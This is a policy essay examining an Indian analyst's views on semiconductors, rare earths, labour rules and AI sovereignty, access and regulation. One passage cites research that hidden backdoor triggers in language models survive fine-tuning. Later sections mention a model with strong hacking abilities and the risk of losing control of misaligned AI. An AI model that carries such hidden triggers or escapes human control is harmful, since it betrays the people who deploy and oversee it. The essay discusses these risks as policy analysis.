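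This is a reasonable way to find out which complaints matter, but Zhengzhou is an awkward example for him. The local government there helped pay for the factory and the workers' housing, which he tells Indian officials to leave to companies. It is also the kind of energetic city government that he admires elsewhere.

### One chip plant, not ten

Kotasthane does support public money for a semiconductor fabrication plant, or "fab", where machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial fab at Dholera, in Gujarat. Kotasthane doesn't expect it to make the country self-sufficient. Even at full capacity, he says, it would meet less than 10 per cent of Indian demand for 28-nanometre chips, a mature type. But it would provide a trained workforce and a set of suppliers, on which India could build something better in 20 years. He told Agarwal that one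 fab is good, but that India doesn't need ten.

He gave no figures for where the benefit runs out. His own account of Bengaluru suggests that one may be too few, because he argues that high-tech firms cluster where there are many employers and skilled workers. Suppliers of specialised gases and chemicals might not move to Gujarat for a single customer. His general point about diminishing returns is still sensible, and he has a better use for the money. India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, so he sees design as its comparative advantage. Intel alone has 16,000 suppliers, and he called rebuilding the whole supply chain at home "futile" in remarks reproduced in Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in the Carbon Copy on the PLI Scheme*.

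Kotasthane judges whether the chip programme is working by comparing what each budget promised with what the government later paid. The government pays its share while a plant is being built, so spending tracks construction. His February 2026 analysis, the Takshashila Institution's *Calm Down and Keep Executing*, found steady growth in payments to plants that package and test chips. For the Dholera fab, the government set money aside in the financial years ending in March 2024 and March 2025 but paid out nothing. It had also spent almost nothing on modernising its own research fab at Mohali.

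The design scheme disappointed Kotasthane most, because it supports the part of the industry where India is strongest. It was supposed to help 100 start-ups bring chips to market. It paid nothing in its first year, 15 per cent of its ₹2 billion budget in the next, then 34 per cent and 52 per cent. He blames the rules, which exclude firms that raise a lot of foreign money and leave it unclear what claim the government has on a firm's inventions. The scheme's regulator is a government company that also works in chip design. He was glad that nobody wanted the subsidy for factories making display panels, which he had never considered strategic.

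Events since February have mostly borne him out. By September 2026, five of the twelve approved units were in commercial production, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). One company, CG Semi, opened a plant in July that will initially package 200 million chips a year (Stan, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, 2026). Dholera is slower, and the minister in charge expects its first wafer in 2028 (Hindustan Times, *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028*, 2026). Tata used the September trade fair to announce partnerships meant to speed up the work there (Webindia123, *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab*, 2026).

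According to Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, the fab will also start with 90-nanometre chips, a much older type than the 28-nanometre ones Tata had advertised. That matters less for Kotasthane's argument than for the government's, because an easier process may be a good way to train people. The Asian Age's *India's Chip Dreams Get Boost* reports that the finance ministry has approved ₹1.25 trillion for a second phase of the programme, more than for the first. The budget Kotasthane examined in February gave that phase only ₹10 billion for its first year.

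### Twelve-hour shifts

Kotasthane's most specific example of a binding constraint concerns chip assembly. Taiwan has a very large chip assembly industry, but he says none of its assembly firms has come to India. The firms said this was partly because they run two 12-hour shifts a day, whereas India requires three eight-hour shifts. Margins are thin, and a third shift means hiring more people. He said no Indian state allowed 12-hour shifts and suggested that a state short of jobs, such as Uttar Pradesh, might try them and let workers decide.

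An ordinance in July 2025 had already raised Gujarat's limit on factory work from nine hours a day to 12, with the worker's written consent and a weekly cap of 48 hours (Oza 2025, *Gujarat Is Latest Of 5 States To Extend Factory Work Hours*). National labour codes took effect that November, and the central government's final rules of May 2026 also cap the week at 48 hours and leave the length of the day flexible (Mukherjee and Mishra 2026, *New Labour Codes*). Most private employers also need state rules, which many states had still not issued by mid-2026 (IFLR, *India's new Labour Codes*). Gujarat has since approved 12-hour shifts at the American company Micron's chip plant in Sanand, and the state called this the first approval of its kind there (Eastern Mirror, *Gujarat approves 12-hour shifts at Micron's Sanand semiconductor facility*).

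The change may not give Taiwanese firms what they want. Staffing a job around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If nobody may work more than 48, that requires three and a half workers, whether shifts last eight hours or 12. Longer shifts reduce handovers and trips in and out of the cleanroom, but they save on staff only if people work overtime, for which Indian employers must pay double. If extra hiring is the problem, Kotasthane identified the wrong rule, because the binding constraint is the weekly cap or the price of overtime.

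Oza, a labour researcher, objects on other grounds. In the Ahmedabad textile factories he describes, many workers already exceed the legal hours, have no written contract and never receive overtime pay. Consent means little to someone who needs the job, and a government that can't enforce the old safeguards is unlikely to enforce new ones. Kotasthane's "let the workers decide" doesn't address either problem, although his view of the Indian state gives reason to expect weak enforcement.

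### Rare earths and the 2028 forecast

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors. China mines more than two-thirds of them and does over 80 per cent of the processing, according to Kotasthane (2026), in *The Geopolitics of Critical Minerals*. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export many of them. Kotasthane thinks China was using up its leverage over the world's manufacturers by doing this, while most commentators took it as evidence of that leverage.

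He compares leverage over a resource to a card that loses value once played. This is partly his usual argument about prices, that a restriction raises the price of the metals enough for others to produce them profitably. A restriction also persuades governments and companies that another could follow, so they start to stockpile, recycle and redesign their products. He borrows the term "creative insecurity" from the political scientist Mark Taylor for the way outside threats push countries to innovate.

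His favourite precedent is rubber. Japan occupied the plantations of Southeast Asia during the Second World War and cut off the West's supply. German chemists had worked out how to make synthetic rubber decades before, but it had stayed marginal while natural rubber was cheap. By the end of the war, synthetic rubber had filled the gap. The shortage was still a crisis, although Kotasthane says there was none. The United States rationed tyres and petrol, and its government paid for most of the synthetic rubber plants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Flexibility and Failure* (2025) draws its lessons from that crisis. The example supports his claim that substitutes arrive, but it doesn't show that they arrive painlessly or that prices alone will bring them.

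Cobalt is a closer match. Rebels invaded the mining region of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo in the late 1970s, and Western governments feared for their supply of cobalt, which they needed for jet engines. Manufacturers turned to composite materials and to molybdenum, which engineers had known could work but had had no reason to use. Governments built stockpiles, and new mines opened in Canada and Australia.

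The most relevant test is China's restriction of rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. By Kotasthane's figures, Japan has since cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from 90 per cent to 60 per cent and halved its consumption. That is progress, but it took about 15 years, and Japan still buys most of its supply from China. UTS (2025) judged that the West's dependence had "barely budged" over the same period. Kotasthane replies that this time is different because China has set up a permanent licensing system aimed at all countries.

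In Takshashila Institution's *Seven Points Worth Thinking About China's Gameplay on Rare Earths* (2025), he also argues that the amounts involved are tiny. The United States imported only $170 million of rare earths in 2024, so even a tenfold rise in price would hardly matter. This is a good argument about prices, but it doesn't deal well with shortages, since the lack of a cheap part can halt production of an expensive product. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #270* reports that one big Indian carmaker had to halve production because it couldn't get magnets.

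Kotasthane would first change the rule that only a state company may extract rare earths from India's beach sands. The rule exists because the sands also contain thorium, which is wanted for the nuclear programme. He would let private firms extract the rare earths and require them to hand over the thorium, and he expects usable supplies within two or three years. He would also push recyclers to recover these metals from old electronics and have India share a stockpile with friendly countries such as Japan. The sands would be of limited help because India's reserves are mostly of light rare earths. China's control is strongest over heavy ones such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat.

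Kotasthane told Agarwal that China's geopolitical leverage over rare earths will be gone by 2028, and that he will say he was wrong if it isn't. He thinks it would be enough for other countries to build 30 to 40 per cent of capacity while substitutes reduce demand, even if some buyers stay with China.

Some evidence supports his view. An expert told The Wire China that the Australian company Lynas has begun separating heavy rare earths in Malaysia and that Noveon is making magnets in Texas. Another company, REalloys, plans to open a plant for heavy rare earth metals in the first half of 2027, according to S&P Global. Tesla has said that its next generation of cars will not use rare earth magnets.

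The timing is doubtful, because the same expert thought China still had leverage in the short and medium term. S&P Global's *Rare earth geology tilts global playing field toward China* (2026) warns of a shortage of heavy rare earths in 2030. According to an interview S&P Global published in September 2026, India will likely have meaningful magnet capacity only around 2029 to 2031 and a mature industry between 2032 and 2035. By 2028, China will probably have less leverage over makers of ordinary motors but still have strong leverage over anyone who needs heavy rare earths, including arms manufacturers.

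Much of the new capacity also depends on governments. The American miner MP Materials has a guaranteed minimum price, a guaranteed buyer and the Pentagon as a shareholder, and the magnet maker Vulcan Elements got a $620 million Pentagon loan. Kotasthane lists these deals as signs that China has overplayed its hand. They are also industrial policy for a chosen sector, and without them the forecast would look much less likely.

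## Artificial intelligence: regulation, sovereignty and adoption

Kotasthane wants India to put most of its effort into using AI and much less into building the most advanced models. He sees AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads through most of the economy and brings benefits mainly through wide use, and he compares it to electricity. He told Agarwal that others see AI as a race, or as something like nuclear weapons, which a country must get first and then deny to everyone else.

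He takes the historical case from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* covers three industrial revolutions. Ding argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, and that a lead in a few new industries mattered less. Kotasthane's example is chemistry. Germans invented many of the processes, but American universities were the first to set up chemical engineering departments, and American industry got more out of the inventions. *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions*, by his colleagues Sharma and Goswami (2025), applies the argument to India. The argument may not transfer well, because Ding's main cases are countries already close to the technological frontier.

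### What adoption depends on

Kotasthane relies on Michael Mazarr of the American think tank RAND to explain what makes a society good at adopting a technology. Mazarr drew seven factors from earlier technological revolutions, and Kotasthane gave Agarwal a quick assessment of India on five of them.

| Mazarr's factor | Kotasthane on India |
|---|---|
| National ambition and will | A good sign, because the government has a measurable goal of becoming a developed country |
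| Unified national identity | Still a problem |
| Shared opportunity | Promising, if AI works in Indian languages and helps as many people as the UPI payment system |
| Active and engaged society | No verdict |
| Effective government institutions | "Our weak link" |
| Learning and adaptive intellectual climate | Education has to stop chasing credentials |
| Diversity and pluralism | No verdict, though he thinks a big country needs pluralism |

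Kotasthane said that India's institutions are not ready for a technological revolution, but did not elaborate. He may be thinking of problems like those he has complained about in the chip design subsidy, which went largely unspent in its early years.

The factors are loose, and China fits them awkwardly. Few people would rate it highly on pluralism, yet Kotasthane's issue brief for the Takshashila Institution, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), credits it with about half the world's AI researchers and with competitive frontier labs. The list is more useful for discussing India's weaknesses than for predicting which countries will do well.

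The brief also explains where he expects India to earn money from AI. He uses Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's division of AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Kotasthane considers India strong only in applications, because its IT companies have spent three decades fitting software to clients' businesses. India's data centres have about 1.5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly a tenth of what China or the United States has, and electricity regulation holds back growth. He calls India a "consumer-integrator", a country that buys chips and models from elsewhere and puts them to use.

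Agarwal worried that AI would destroy this business, since much of India's service exports consists of simple, repeatable work for rich clients. Kotasthane was not worried for the country. He said the industry grew without protection and has survived earlier shocks, and that new companies will replace any that fail. But he expected trouble for companies that charge clients by the number of people they supply. His answer addresses companies, but the larger public problem is what happens to the workers, since a firm can survive by using AI to do the same work with half the staff.

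### Four meanings of sovereignty

*Technological sovereignty* is a country's ability to use and develop technology without being coerced by suppliers. Kotasthane distinguishes four versions. Some people mean self-sufficiency, with every part of the AI supply chain at home. Others mean base capability, which he illustrates with India's nuclear weapons, which are far fewer than Russia's or the United States' but enough to deter an attack. Many Europeans mean the capacity to innovate, so that they can build whatever comes after today's language models instead of trying to catch up with them. The fourth version is dominating one segment of the supply chain so thoroughly that nobody risks coercing the country.

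Kotasthane thinks self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the superpowers, because the United States depends on foreign talent and China on foreign chipmaking machines. He would prefer that India dominate one segment, and he suggests chip design. Foreign companies with design centres in India could not find as many trained people elsewhere, so they can't leave quickly.

This fits his view that leverage lasts only while a country refrains from using it, but it is doubtful whether India has much. The brief acknowledges that foreign firms own most of the designs that Indian engineers produce. It also cites a government estimate that India's own chip design companies together earn less than ₹1.5 billion a year. If India tried to withhold its engineers' work, they would lose their jobs.

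He makes an exception for defence. He told Agarwal that the armed forces will need their own models and computing power, and the brief extends the exception to intelligence analysis and the protection of critical infrastructure. India could take a reliable open-source model, adjust it with further training (fine-tuning), and run it on machines it controls, so it wouldn't have to train a frontier model from scratch.

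Kotasthane rules out Chinese models for these uses because nobody can audit their training data, and because research shows that some hidden triggers for bad behaviour survive fine-tuning. Both objections also apply to an American model whose training India did not see, so such a model may not be "reliable" either. By his own reasoning, the safest base is an Indian model such as the one Sarvam AI trained from scratch and released in March 2026. It is weaker than the frontier models, as he says, so India would be giving up some performance for security.

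### CUDA and the computing subsidy

Nvidia's chips dominate AI partly because of CUDA, the company's software for programming them. Developers have built on CUDA for more than a decade, so anyone who switches to another company's chips has to rework a lot of code. Kotasthane wants the Indian government to fund open-source software that sits between the chips and popular programming tools such as PyTorch. The same program would then run on a chip from Nvidia, AMD or Google. Projects such as TVM and MLIR already do parts of this job.

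He likes the idea because Indian programmers already contribute heavily to Python, one layer up, and because it would cost little compared with a chip plant. It would also fit Indian government policy, which, according to Carnegie India (2026), has favored open-source software for three decades, particularly in public procurement.

However, Nvidia's rivals have had more money and a stronger motive to end CUDA's dominance, and they haven't managed it. A bigger limitation is that AMD and Google are also American. Translation software would protect Indian users from Nvidia's prices and product plans, but not from American export controls, which Kotasthane also counts as part of the danger. To avoid those controls, India would need non-American chips. He rules out Huawei's on security grounds, which leaves the Indian firms now trying to design AI chips, and he wants government programmes to support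 them. The proposal makes most sense as preparation in case those firms succeed.

The government has put much of its money into computing power instead. Its IndiaAI Mission offers start-ups cheap access to the graphics chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models. Kotasthane's colleague Bharath Reddy criticised the plan in Moneycontrol's *GoI’s Rs 10,000 crore plan for a ‘sovereign AI’ computing infrastructure*. He argued that the state should spend on things that private companies don't normally provide. The Economic Times has since reported that more than three-quarters of the mission's GPUs are idle, even though they rent for only about ₹65 an hour.

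That supports Reddy, although slow approvals or poor service could also explain idle machines. Kotasthane is less critical. Sarvam trained its model on the mission's chips, and he takes this as proof that India can build what it needs for a narrow set of sensitive uses.

### Who can get the best models

Kotasthane told Agarwal that "the models are now available to many countries" and credited the Chinese company DeepSeek with the change. Two events in 2026 cast doubt on that claim.

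In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave access to only about forty organisations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 39 were American and the other was a British government institute. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked to try the model on their own systems. On 12 June Anthropic said the US government had ordered it to block foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had to disable both, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. India lost access even though it has a large share of the world's chip designers.

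American and Indian officials held talks that month on keeping access open, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that India's IT ministry also began building its own capacity to test critical software.

Good evidence for Kotasthane's claim came a month later, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard. So his claim holds for very good models, but it can fail for the newest ones. Even a short delay matters in cybersecurity, because whoever gets the model first can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have the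 same tool.

His written position had been more careful than his remark to Agarwal. In the April brief, he describes American technology as the best available but says access to it is unreliable. His example is a Biden administration rule that would have capped India's imports of advanced chips at the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years. The Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025 without settling on a replacement. He therefore recommends using American models where they are best, Chinese open-source models where they are useful, and Indian models where dependence is unacceptable.

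The mixture depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. In the brief, Kotasthane argues that India will get open Chinese models whether China builds them on American chips or on its own. He overlooks the possibility that Beijing stops the releases. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. If the releases stopped, Indian companies could keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

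Chinmayi Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a danger even if the open-weight releases continue. She compares them to Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which a cheap or free product leads customers to buy everything that goes with it. Kotasthane would keep Chinese hardware out, which would solve part of this problem.

The June order strengthened the case of Indians who want much more than he does. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, about five times the total announced budget of the computing plan that Reddy criticised. In *What Silicon Valley’s Open-Weight AI Push Means for India*, the journalist R. Sridharan (2026) insists that India must not give up on its own language models, even as American companies promote open ones. Others, including Infosys co-founder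 Nandan Nilekani, still favour applications, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*.

None of these people was answering Kotasthane, but their strongest point against him is that a country can't build a model in the week after it loses access to one. He would presumably reply that a few well-chosen Indian models, plus whatever is free to download, are enough to get by. That seems right for most businesses, but less convincing for a bank that needs the best available tool to check its own security.

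### Rules for AI at home

Kotasthane's signed work on AI is mostly about who supplies the technology. His clearest position on regulation is that India should refuse to join any international coalition that restricts the release of open-source models. Takshashila has published more on domestic rules, but its positions are not necessarily his.

The Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence through the Samaaj-Sarkaar-Bazaar Lens* (2025) uses the same framework of society, state and market as *Missing in Action*. It recommends a layered system, with core principles such as privacy and security preferably set out in a single law and separate guidelines for each sector. Regulators would weigh costs and benefits before acting, and AI companies would disclose information voluntarily.

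The government has been even more reluctant to legislate. Its November 2025 guidelines are light-touch, and it relies on existing laws, targeted amendments and voluntary measures, according to *India’s AI Policy Landscape* (2026). Experts quoted in MLex's *AI regulation in India needs teeth, enforcement of clear laws, experts say* wanted clearer, enforceable rules on deepfakes, copyright and lost jobs. By April 2026 there was a proposed framework, but legal experts warned that it could favour large technology firms and still leave gaps on copyright and jobs, according to MLex's *Data moats, copyright gaps cloud India's AI plans for machine learning*.

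Relying on existing laws works only if they are in force. India's data protection act was passed in 2023 but takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The lawyer Pranav Rai thinks India may be right to build its capacity for oversight first rather than rush into a full AI statute. That is close to Kotasthane's view that a plan that ignores implementation was never a good plan. But Rai's argument supports hiring and training regulators now. If India waited without doing so, it would lack both an AI statute and the capacity for oversight.

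There is a smaller version of the same disagreement over deepfakes. The government has proposed that synthetic content carry a clearly visible label for its whole duration, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). The Takshashila Institution's *Do Deepfakes Need Separate Regulations* (2025) questioned whether India needed additional rules at all. It also doubted that a state without a great deal of capacity could administer a Danish proposal to give people copyright over their own likeness.

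### Paying for training data

Takshashila's most detailed work on AI rules concerns copyright. In December 2025 a government committee proposed that AI developers get automatic permission to train on copyrighted work and pay for it with a share of their global revenue. A single body would collect the money and pass it on to creators, who could not opt out.

In early 2026 the Takshashila Institution responded with its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, published by the programme that Kotasthane chairs. The first half works through the proposal's likely results, much as he teaches his students to do. Indian start-ups might move to Singapore or the United States to avoid the charge. Foreign developers might leave India, or avoid Indian data and produce models that represent the country poorly. The central body would have to verify who owns billions of pieces of data and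 decide what each is worth. Takshashila expects most of the money to go to established artists and intermediaries, if it is paid out at all, and points to a labour welfare fund where ₹52 billion went undistributed.

The administrative objections are the strongest, because nobody has a good way to measure how much one article or song contributed to a model. The prediction that foreign companies will leave is weaker. Takshashila cites as precedent a Canadian law that made technology platforms pay for news, and says the platforms then switched the service off. Meta did, but Google kept its service running and agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

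Takshashila would let developers train on anything publicly available unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable form, such as robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should leave alone. Creators who opted out could join cooperatives that negotiate licences for them. This approach requires much less of the state but shifts the work to creators. A photographer, for example, can't put a robots.txt file on someone else's website that has copied her pictures.

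She would also have to prove any infringement herself or leave that to a cooperative, which Takshashila considers better equipped to sue. Takshashila wants developers to keep careful records of where their data came from, but it objects to the committee's demand that they disclose their training data in detail. Unless a court or regulator can inspect those records, even a cooperative has little chance of winning.

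### Dangerous models

Kotasthane addressed the dangers of advanced AI most directly in May 2026, in a piece on the model Mythos in *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI*. He rejected the argument that its hacking abilities justified keeping chips from China. First, he argued, such abilities don't change national power as nuclear weapons did, and he had written in the April brief that other companies would soon match them. Second, the United States uses cyberattacks too, so the problem is the lack of credible rules for deploying AI, which neither Washington nor Beijing has solved. Third, a model that can find thousands of unpatched flaws exposes every country that runs the software, whoever trained the model, so India should improve its defences.

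The advice on defence is sound. The comparison with electricity is less helpful here because it explains how a technology makes a country richer, but not whether some uses are too dangerous to spread. If other companies will soon match Mythos, criminals may soon have the same abilities. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Kotasthane opposes limits on such releases because they would narrow India's choices, but he doesn't weigh that against the harm a freely available hacking model could do to India.

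Neither the newsletter piece nor the brief discusses whether people could lose control of an advanced AI system. Takshashila's 2025 paper lists loss of control and misaligned artificial general intelligence among the risks and calls for shared resources for safety research. But it favours voluntary disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with risks of that size.

It also fits poorly with Kotasthane's own method, which prescribes regulation for information asymmetry and negative externalities. There is information asymmetry because a developer knows far more than the public about what its model can do, and a negative externality because most victims of a cyberattack have no part in the sale.
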